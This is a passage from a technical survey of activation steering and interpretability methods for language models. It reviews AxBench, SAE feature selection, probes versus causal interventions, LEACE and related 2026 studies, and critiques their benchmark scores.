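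The strength of an addition also has no natural limit. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the hidden vector to have the desired effect. Even a moderate addition can produce abnormal outputs if the natural hidden vectors lie on a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tested this with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the hidden vector in a straight line between two answers gave outputs unlike the model's normal ones, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural hidden vectors gave much more natural outputs. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar difference when steering a model's estimate of a numerical average.

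*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, with probability one, adding a random steering vector gives a hidden vector that no prompt produces exactly. This doesn't show that the edited vector is far from natural ones. There are only countably many prompts, so no prompt produces almost any given point in the space, including points extremely close to natural vectors. The important questions are how far away the edited vector is and how the later layers respond to it. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests that the later layers pull slightly disturbed vectors back towards natural ones, and that steering works when it pushes a vector into a different natural region. If so, a small addition may fail even along a direction that matters, because the model corrects it.

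Adding back an SAE's reconstruction error keeps an unedited vector natural. But a feature swap combines some of the source's features with the base's remaining features and error, so like other swaps it can produce an unnatural vector. Clamping a feature to a large value is more like adding a steering direction. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trained a diffusion model on natural hidden vectors and used it to move edited vectors back towards them. This improved SAE steering in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But the correction also changes the intervention, so in a causal test, part of the result may come from the diffusion model.

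*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports more divergence than the natural baseline for mean-difference additions, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS swaps. The measurements came from different layers and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the three methods. Setting a threshold for divergence is also difficult. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags an edited activation if its distance from the natural average exceeds 2, after scaling by the natural covariance. If natural activations follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, a typical one is about √d from the average on this scale, or about 28 when d is 768. The threshold would therefore flag nearly every activation unless the activations are first reduced to a few dimensions.

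DAS can be trained to reduce divergence. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* adds a penalty for the distance between each swapped vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended values of all the variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty moved the vectors produced by Boundless DAS swaps closer to the natural distribution without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the learned subspaces transferred better to new classes. The method needs natural examples of every combination of values that a swap might create, and the language-model dataset contained few of them.

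## Steering generated text in AxBench and related tests

Every swap so far had a predicted answer, such as "are", "Asia" or 32. Steering usually has a looser goal, such as getting a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in whatever it writes. Many different replies would meet that goal, and strong enough steering can produce the right words while ruining the rest of the text. A steering test therefore has to measure both whether the concept appears and whether the text is still usable.

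Control is weaker evidence than a successful swap, but it is what many people want from these tools. Open-ended text also allows tests on hundreds of concepts for which nobody has written a high-level causal model.

### Probes, SAEs and two lenses

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probes and SAEs with two tools that translate hidden vectors into words, the logit lens and the tuned lens. A language model multiplies its last hidden vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies this matrix to a hidden vector from an earlier layer, so each of the lens's features is one token of the vocabulary. The tuned lens applies a learned linear transformation to the vector before multiplying it by the same matrix.

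All four tools turn a hidden vector into features, but only the SAE comes with a decoder that turns edited features back into a hidden vector. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues used a low-rank pseudoinverse as the decoder, because the exact inverse of the unembedding is numerically unstable. They then set the feature for the chosen topic to α times the largest feature value and decoded the result. For probes, they skipped the decoder and added the probe's weights to the hidden vector. As a baseline, they added a mean-difference direction from 200 sentence pairs in the same way.

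The experiments covered ten topics, including yoga, coffee, snow and San Francisco, on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters), Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion). The 210 prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?", were open enough to allow any of the topics, and the models wrote 30 tokens in reply.

Bhalla and colleagues' first metric, the intervention success rate, is the share of replies that contain the topic word. Their second is the coherence of the replies at a given success rate. Llama 3.1 rated coherence, which covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. On 100 replies per model, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. Bhalla and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model, but it gave the worst replies good scores because a text that repeats one word twenty times is very predictable.

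The lenses did best of the four tools. While coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and mean differences needed larger edits and lost more coherence. Asking the model to talk about the topic beat all these methods, except on GPT-2 small, which can't follow instructions.

The choice of test explains much of the lenses' lead. The logit lens's feature for "yoga" is by construction tied to the token "yoga", and the test counts replies that contain that word. In GPT-2 small, the lenses succeeded far more often when the edit came in a late layer, close to the output. When the edit was too strong, Gemma wrote "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga". So editing the feature may make the model say a word but have little to do with how the model represents the topic. The logit lens also had no feature for writing in French, one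 of three harder concepts that Bhalla and colleagues tried. Prompting generally did best on those three, and no other method was consistent across models and concepts.

The test also put SAEs at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues did not add the reconstruction error back. They compared success rates at equal edit size, ‖h' − h‖/‖h‖, which for an SAE includes the error it makes before anyone changes a feature. That error alone was 0.38 in Gemma and 1.64 in GPT-2 small; replacing the hidden vector with zeros would give 1. It made SAE edits look large, even though replies generated with the reconstruction alone were about as coherent as usual.

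Bhalla and colleagues attribute most of the SAEs' poor steering to wrong labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to be about beans. Wrong labels can't explain why the probes also steered poorly, because the probes reached 100% accuracy on test data for every topic.

They also found that probe and mean-difference edits pointed in similar directions, and that SAE edits were somewhat similar to both. The lens edits were nearly perpendicular to the SAE edits, even on topics where both succeeded. More than one direction can therefore make a model write about yoga, so steering successfully with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of yoga.

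### How AxBench makes its concepts and data

Ten topics are too few to rank methods with much confidence. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with 500 concepts for each of four sites: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter version. The concepts are short, plain-language descriptions from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the features of public SAEs with labels written by a language model. Every concept therefore has an SAE feature that is supposed to represent it.

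For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that include the concept while answering ordinary instructions. The Gemma model itself wrote another 72 replies without the concept, and these are the same for every concept. The supervised methods learn from these 144 examples.

The benchmark then has two tasks. In the detection task, a method scores new texts by how strongly the concept is present. These texts include hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. If the concept is river banks, a hard negative might be about a bank that lends money. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

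In the steering task, the model answers instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection, while the method being tested edits the model's hidden vectors. Steering directions are all added to those vectors. Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the method on the other five.

The mean difference, the probe and the SAE's decoder each supply a direction to add. So does ReFT-r1, a new method in the same paper, which trains one unit-length vector w for both tasks. The product h·w, with negative values set to zero, is the detection score of a token. During training, the method adds a multiple of w to every hidden vector in the text:

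h' = h + m w

where m is the average of the k highest detection scores in that text. Gradient descent then adjusts w to make the replies that contain the concept more probable, with a penalty on the detection scores outside the top k.

### Three ratings and a harmonic mean

A language model judges each steered reply. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the reply includes the concept (c), how well it answers the instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

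3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with SAE features. When they amplified a feature for China and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction. An ordinary average would be 1, but the harmonic mean is 0. With a feature for alcohol, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then added a warning to drink responsibly. That reply got 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

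The rule penalizes a method that inserts the concept by ignoring the question, which seems right. It also limits a reply's score to 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Since every score above zero is at least 1, an average of 0.2 means at least 80% of the replies got a zero on one or more criteria.

A single mistake by the judge can therefore reduce a good reply's score to 0. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature for ornithology and asked for the history of Walt Disney. The model described Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave 0 for the concept and 1 for each of the other two ratings, so the reply scored 0 overall. A concept rating of 2 would have raised the overall score to 1.2. They found several such cases, and in a small trial Danish students gave higher scores than GPT-4o-mini on some of the ratings. The trial did not show clearly that the judge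 favours one steering method over another, but it was too small to rule this out.

GPT-4o-mini, the judge, also wrote the positive training examples and the prompts for the prompting baseline. Methods that train the model to reproduce those examples, such as fine-tuning and ReFT-r1, may score higher if the judge gives better ratings to text in its own style. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

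### The AxBench scores

The table shows the detection score, averaged over the four sites, and the steering score at each site. A dash means Wu and colleagues did not run the method on that task or model. Prompting, full fine-tuning and LoRA don't act on a single site, so their scores vary between the layers of one model only because each site has its own concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering: 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
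|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning: LoReFT | – | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning: all weights | – | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning: LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Mean difference | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE, feature with the concept's label | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
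| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| First principal component | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. LoReFT is a version of the ReFT method described earlier. Full fine-tuning took a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues ran it on only 20 concepts.

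Prompting clearly scores highest on the larger model and roughly ties with LoReFT on the smaller one. Because prompting involves no claim about where the model stores a concept, its score is more useful in a comparison of representations as a reference for how well the model can do the task at all than as a competing result. On the smaller model that score is only about 0.7, so at least 30% of the replies received a zero even when the model had been told directly what to include.

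By the same reasoning, the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about one in six SAE-steered replies scored above zero. For the mean difference the limit is about one in four, so both methods failed on most replies. Wu and colleagues also compared methods concept by concept, counting ties as half a win, and the mean difference had a real but modest lead over the SAE, with a win rate of 59%.

ReFT-r1, which trains on text like the text it must produce, did far better than any other single direction. The supervised methods in RAVEL also did better the more closely their training resembled the test. This resemblance can't fully explain ReFT-r1's result, because Wu and colleagues also trained a plain steering vector to make the same replies more probable, without the detection part, and it averaged only 0.03, the lowest score of all.

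In AxBench, the probe is among the best methods for detection but close to the worst for steering. It beat the mean difference in CausalGym, where the test was a swap along one direction. When AxBench adds the same kinds of direction to the activations, the mean difference scores more than twice as high as the probe, as we would expect from the two-coordinate example. AxBench didn't test a random direction, so it's unclear whether the probe's score of 0.10 is better than a random direction of the same size would get.

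Detection is easier than the scores suggest. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's hidden vectors, reached 0.91. Also, one model wrote the training texts with the concept and another wrote those without it, so a direction that separates the two sets may partly reflect differences in the two models' writing styles. If so, adding the mean difference to steer Gemma would push it towards GPT-4o-mini's style as well as the concept.

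*AxBench*'s concepts are also mostly topics. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) sorted them into categories and found that 20% concern programming and the web and 7% science, while none requires a particular language, writing system or output format. A ranking of methods on this benchmark may not hold for behaviours such as honesty or refusal.

### Choosing features by what they do

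One objection to the SAE rows in the table is that a Neuronpedia label describes the texts on which a feature is active, which may not be what the feature makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish input features, whose activity tracks patterns in the text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. They score every feature for each role and find that few score highly on both. Dropping the features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with supervised methods.

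This fits the second SAE row, for which Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature that best detects each concept. Detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering didn't improve, as we would expect if different features detect and produce a concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen got a different result in May 2026. They treated each SAE feature as a ready-made probe that predicts a tag on a Stack Exchange post when the feature is active on enough of the post's tokens. For each forum, they scored how well every feature matched every tag, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma with these features, using the tags as concepts, and scored the replies with AxBench's ratings.

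On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as AxBench's figure for LoRA, but prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the settings on seven forums at layer 32, and the method also worked at layer 17 and on four forums not used for tuning. When they steered with 100 random features and those features' Neuronpedia labels, the score was close to AxBench's low figure, so the difference comes from the choice of features and labels rather than another change in the set-up.

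The output score mattered little. Features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose without it, only by how well they matched the tags, steered almost as well. This is surprising because choosing features by detection had no benefit in AxBench. AxBench ranked features by their highest activation in each text, while Jørgensen and Hansen looked at how often a feature was active and penalised false alarms heavily. But the bigger difference is in which concepts they tested.

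### Whether the two tests ask the same thing

AxBench starts with a given concept and measures how well each method can bring it into the text. Jørgensen and Hansen choose concepts based on which features the dictionary contains. Suppose an SAE has good features for 50 of a forum's 1,000 tags. Their test would score it on those 50, while AxBench would draw tags at random and include the failures in the average. Both scores would be correct. The first shows that the dictionary contains features that steer well and that labelled text can be used to find them. The second is more relevant to someone who needs a feature for a particular concept.

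The tags are also easier concepts than the Neuronpedia labels. Prompting scored higher on them than on AxBench's concepts, probably because "baseball" is easier to follow than a long description of when a feature is active. LoRA would probably have scored higher too, but Jørgensen and Hansen used its AxBench score and didn't train it on the new tags. So the claim that SAEs match LoRA rests on scores from two different sets of concepts. LoRA was also the weakest fine-tuning method on this model, scoring about 0.6, compared with 0.77 for LoReFT and 1.07 for prompting.

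Easier labels don't account for all of the improvement, however. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared the features their method selected with random ones, using the old Neuronpedia labels for both, and the selected features still steered better. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAE features and prompting had almost closed, so the steered model included the concept nearly as reliably as the prompted one. It lost mainly on the other two ratings, and Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage".

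Jørgensen and Hansen say that they also departed from AxBench by tuning a separate strength for every feature, where AxBench used one value throughout. But according to the AxBench paper, it too chose the strength separately for each concept. AxBench picked the best of 14 strengths from only five replies at each, and most of those replies will have scored 0. Jørgensen and Hansen used 20 replies at each of 20 strengths, with repeated cross-validation, so they were less likely to settle on a bad value by chance.

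A fair comparison needs a common rule for choosing steering strength, but allowing the strength to vary also makes the results harder to interpret. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. If strength can change what a direction does, then searching over strengths partly selects the effect, and the best result is weaker evidence of what the direction represents. Hewitt trained the vector to behave this way, so ordinary steering directions may not, but the result shows that lengthening a vector doesn't always produce more of the same effect.

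The SAE result also hasn't carried over to a second model. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 well with features from Llama Scope, the SAE collection that MIB used. A fair comparison would run their selection method on concepts fixed in advance, and train ReFT-r1, LoRA and the mean difference on the same concepts.

### The reply from AxBench, and later trained methods

Wu and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They attribute the weak SAE scores at least partly to the automatic labels, which favour individual words over broader ideas, and suggest repeating the test when better labels exist. They still argue for supervised directions on grounds of cost. A researcher can add a new concept from 144 cheap examples without retraining the rest of the dictionary, and they released directions for about 16,000 concepts to demonstrate this. But someone has to name each concept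 first, which an SAE doesn't require.

Their next paper, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), focused on training steering directions rather than on SAEs. It trains an intervention both to promote a concept and to suppress it, favoring replies with the concept when promoting it and replies without it when suppressing it. This method beat the earlier training methods on AxBench and narrowed the gap with prompting.

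Later methods have closed more of the gap. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reran AxBench's 500 concepts on the smaller Gemma in November 2026 and found that a small trained add-on, called a shift adapter, steers nearly as well as LoRA. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports higher scores than prompting, the best of the published AxBench baselines. For each model, it trains one network on many concepts. The network then adjusts the model's attention according to the context, including for concepts it hasn't seen. So AxBench's most quoted finding, that nothing beats prompting, no longer holds for trained interventions in general. But MetaSteer does not identify a fixed direction for a concept, so its success is little evidence about what directions or SAE features represent.

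### Removing concepts from images

*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses images, so it can measure a classifier's accuracy instead of relying on a model judge's ratings. An image model can compress a picture into one final vector, so there is no need to choose which token or layer to edit. The test removes a concept by projecting out a single direction, then passes the result to a small classifier trained on top of the frozen image model.

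They measure collateral damage, which is the drop in the classifier's accuracy on images that never had the concept, and steering disparity, which is the share of the concept's harm that remains after removing the concept's direction. If stamping a word across photos lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, and removing the direction brings it back to 86%, the disparity is (90 − 86) / (90 − 50) = 0.1. A disparity of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none.

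Measuring disparity requires the same image with and without the concept, so Zaigrajew and colleagues used artificial changes, such as the word "husky" printed over photos of cats. They measured damage on real collections too, including CelebA, where the classifier tells men from women and the concepts are other facial attributes, and ISIC, a set of skin lesion images. In the table, the CelebA and ISIC figures come from the image model DINOv2, and the last two columns come from another image model, SigLIP.

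| Direction | Detection (AUROC), CelebA | Damage in points, CelebA | Damage in points, ISIC | Disparity, "husky" on cats | Disparity, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (support vector machine) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Probe (logistic regression) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 2.3 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Mean difference | 0.83 | 15.3 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Mean difference of SAE features | 0.83 | 16.2 | 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
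| SAE, 16 selected features | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.56 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

On the real photos, the probes do almost no damage, while the mean difference does a great deal. On the printed words, the mean difference removes most of the harm, while the probes leave much of it in place. This reversal probably comes from the data. Bald people in CelebA are mostly men, so the average difference between bald and other faces includes much of the difference between men and women, and removing it hurts the classifier. A probe can give little weight to other features that vary with baldness. In the printed-word data, the two images in each pair differ only in the word, so the mean difference includes little else. The two-coordinate example showed the same dependence on pairs.

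SwordBench also includes the pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend in place of a probe's weights. The pattern gets the same scores as the mean difference, as their formula implies when there are two classes.

The selected SAE features do about as little damage as the probes, and neither has a clear advantage. On ISIC, the SAE features lead the best probe by less than a point, with margins of error of more than two points. Low damage is also weak evidence on its own, because an edit that does nothing also does no damage. One SAE method in the benchmark had damage of just 0.01 on CelebA, but its direction for a typical attribute was almost identical to its direction for some other attribute, so it can hardly have isolated each one. RAVEL avoids this problem by measuring both halves of the score on the same data, which is difficult with real photos because nobody has photos of the same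 face with and without the attribute.

Some concepts may not fit in one direction. For photos degraded with noise or blur, no method in the main SigLIP results removed more than about a fifth of the harm, although most could detect the degradation perfectly. SwordBench also edits only the image model's final vector, so it shows what information a new classifier can use from that vector but doesn't test how the model's own layers use it.

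### Steering with the model's own neurons

All the directions above, apart from those of the logit lens, come from labelled examples or a trained dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried directions that a model already contains. Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed output vector, which the layer multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the hidden vector. The output vector therefore acts as a kind of steering direction in contexts where the neuron is active, and a researcher can add the same vector by hand.

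Shone and Dunlap used either an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose a neuron for a concept, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron, and a readout of what its vector contributes to the output. In open-weight models, the chosen vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than a search for keywords or similar text.

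This weakens one argument for SAEs. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons seemed too muddled to interpret, but here neurons steered well without a trained dictionary. (These neurons are not the coordinates that beat SAE features in MIB.) The neurons were also chosen partly for their effect on the output, a criterion that Arad, Mueller and Belinkov recommend for SAE features and that AxBench's Neuronpedia labels leave out. So some of the difference between neurons in this test and SAE features in AxBench may come from how they were chosen. Separating the effect of selection from the effect of using neurons or SAE features would require the same agent to choose from both sets, for the same concepts, with the same information about each candidate.

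## When reading a property and changing it come apart

Linear probes in AxBench detected concepts about as well as any other method, with an AUROC of 0.94, but were among the worst at steering. The two-coordinate example showed how even a perfect probe can steer poorly. Four studies from 2026 measured this gap in real models. All four also edited SAE features, so they help show whether the problem is specific to probes.

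### Removing what a probe finds

Researchers first tested probes causally by deleting the information the probes had found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) trained a probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden vectors of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They projected the probe's direction out of the vectors, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT's predictions became. Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries, but deleting parts of speech made the predictions much worse, while deleting phrase boundaries had almost no effect. A probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what the model relied on.

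Removing a single property can require deleting many directions, and each deletion also removes any other information encoded along that direction. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by deleting an equal number of random directions.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the repeated deletions with one formula. For a property with two values, it is

h' = h − δ × [w·(h − μ)] / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

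where δ is the mean difference, μ is the average hidden vector and Σ is the covariance matrix. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can then predict the property better than a constant guess, and that the formula changes the hidden vectors as little as possible. It reads the property with one direction, w, and writes along another, δ, which is the pairing that gave the right answers in the two-coordinate example.

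Completely removing a property can mislead researchers when it is correlated with another property. Suppose that a and b are each +1 or −1, equally often, and agree in 90% of texts. The hidden vector is (a, b) and the model's output is b, so the model doesn't use a. LEACE removes every linear trace of a, including the one in b, which leaves (0, b − 0.8a). In the 90% of texts where a and b agree, the output shrinks to a fifth of its size, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses a. Deleting only the probe's direction, (1, 0), leaves the output unchanged, but b still predicts a with 90% accuracy.

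Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) argue that such an intervention should be both complete, removing all of the property, and selective, removing nothing else. No edit can do both in this example. In a real model, a and b might be a city's country and its language. A drop in performance after a removal therefore shows only that the model used something the edit removed, which may not be the property the researcher meant to remove. Performance may also hold up even though the model uses the property, because LEACE leaves non-linear traces that later layers may be able to use.

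### Invented entities

The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 usually makes up an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that doesn't exist. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) tested whether the model's activations nevertheless distinguished invented entities from real ones, using 50 questions about each. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC 1.000), yet the model gave made-up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

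The detection task may be easier than that score suggests. The length of the name's input vector, before any layer has processed it, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. The probe may be responding partly to how unusual a name is.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to turn detection into refusal in several ways:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference between invented and real | More made-up answers |
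| Adding a direction built by hand from the unembedding | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Amplifying an SAE feature up to 50 times | No change in refusals, two real answers lost |
| Deleting the 500 MLP neurons that best separate the two sets | No change |

The SAE feature failed even though it was a good detector, active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. The direction in the second row partly succeeded, and the model still answered all 50 real questions. But Galeone and colleagues built that direction from output words rather than from differences between the model's hidden vectors. They averaged the unembedding's vectors for cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The direction does separate invented from real entities, but it may steer the model because it directly promotes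 cautious openings.

For contrast, they looked at whether the model puts JSON output inside a Markdown code block, which was easy to control. They subtracted the unembedding's vector for the code-block marker from its vector for an opening brace. Adding the result in the last six layers removed the code block every time. None of 100 random directions of the same length did so. The same vector also detected which format the model was about to use.

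This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the format example doesn't show that a direction learned for detection can control the behaviour. Adding the brace's own output vector just before the output raises the brace's score almost by construction, much as editing the logit lens's "yoga" feature made models write "yoga". When Galeone and colleagues instead built a format direction from recorded hidden vectors, it was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

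### What the cosine measures

Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction from the unembedding and measured its angle to the detection directions. Its cosine was 0.12 with the hand-built detection direction and −0.06 with the mean difference. Identical directions have a cosine of 1, while two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. The cosine between the refusal direction and the hand-built detection direction was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and it was almost the same in Gemma before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200).

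The word lists that Galeone and colleagues used could explain most of this small positive value, which they treat as a stable property of language models. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while one promotes "It" and the other opposes it. If the vectors for all the words were perpendicular and equally long, these three overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The lists were the same for every model, so the agreement between models may come largely from them.

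They also warn against using the cosine to predict whether a behaviour can be steered, for three reasons. First, the cosine measured with a data-driven detection direction was near chance for both format and invented entities, although only format was easy to control. Second, there is no single detection direction to measure from. The mean difference and the hand-built direction both detected invented entities almost perfectly, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. Third, an angle doesn't show how well a direction detects a property. The direction that controlled format also detected it almost perfectly, whereas the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7.

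The four models' behaviour supports the warning. The cosine was low both in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which refused every question about an invented entity, and in Gemma, which usually made up an answer.

Galeone and colleagues report a partial fix: rotating the hand-built detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On 60 new questions about invented entities, adding the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for names that sound invented, and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The answer got worse on only one of 55 real questions. But the comparison was with the unedited model, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated direction and 18 times with the rotated one.

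### A truth probe split into SAE features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, started with a probe whose direction affects behaviour and asked which SAE features are responsible for that effect. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 was told to answer incorrectly when judging factual statements as true or false. At layer 20, the probe still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

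Because an SAE rebuilds the hidden vector from its features, the probe's score is approximately a sum over them, where z_i is a feature's activity and d_i its decoder direction:

w·h ≈ Σ z_i (w·d_i)

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which measures how sensitive that preference is to a small change in the feature.

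The two rankings had 12 features in common among their top 100. That is about 20 times as many as chance would give, but still a small minority. It would be wrong to conclude that only 12% of the probe's features drive behaviour, because a high gradient doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Tiwari and colleagues tested the effects by removing 16 features at a time and counting how many answers changed:

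| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by a mask fitted to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

In every case the model still answered "True" or "False". The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference between the second and third rows either, because removing the features most aligned with the probe took away more than twice as much of the hidden vector's length.

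The first row shows that the probe did point to features that affect the answer. Tiwari and colleagues fitted the mask to reproduce the probe's score from a few features, taking into account both their alignment and their activity. The mask never used the model's answers, yet removing its 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. Ranking features by alignment alone missed them because it ignored activity, as Tiwari and colleagues also conclude.

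Counting changed answers may also have exaggerated some of the differences. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times before any edit. An edit that pushed every answer towards "True" could change at most 90 of them, or 11%, while a push towards "False" could change up to 710. Removing the features high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". A feature set with an equally strong effect in the other direction would have scored lower. The average change in the model's preference would be a fairer measure.

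Removing more of the features shared by both rankings raised the share of changed answers to 31% at 96 features, but the share then fell to 10% at 126 because the later features pushed answers in the opposite direction. When features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing 28 shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that only the probe ranked highly. The shared features still had the larger effect, but the gap was smaller than in the main results. All of these results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

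### Three reasons a probe mispredicts an edit

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an exact formula for the gap. The probe here is a regression that predicts the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, from one feature's score. Its slope predicts how much any edit to the score will change the output. If the output rises by 0.5 for every unit of the score across natural texts, an edit that raises the score by 2 should raise the output by 1. This predicted change is ρ.

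The gradient gives another prediction. Let F(h) be the model's output and Δ(h) the change that the edit makes to the hidden vector. Then

α = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

where ∇F(h) describes how quickly the output changes as each coordinate changes. The difference between the two predictions is

ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s comes from curvature, because the probe fits a straight line across texts while the gradient measures the slope at each text. The term c, for omitted variables, arises because other parts of the hidden vector usually vary with the score, but the edit doesn't change them. The term e is non-zero if the edit tends to be larger or smaller on texts where the model is more sensitive to it.

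The paper illustrates each term with a tiny example. The table adds the true average effect of each edit, which follows directly from the formula for the output:

| Hidden vector | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Gradient's prediction | True effect | Non-zero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is −1 or 1 | h³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | s = −2 |
| (x, x) | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | c = 1 |
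| h is 0 or 2 | h²/4 | Set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | e = −0.5 |

In the second row, the probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly because the two coordinates are always equal. But the model's output depends only on the second coordinate, so editing the first doesn't change it. This part of the gap between reading a property and changing it most resembles the difference between a filter and a pattern that Haufe and colleagues described.

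In the third row, the gradient predicts twice the true effect, while the probe happens to be exactly right. A gradient is reliable for small edits, but removing a feature can be a large edit.

### How large the gap is in practice

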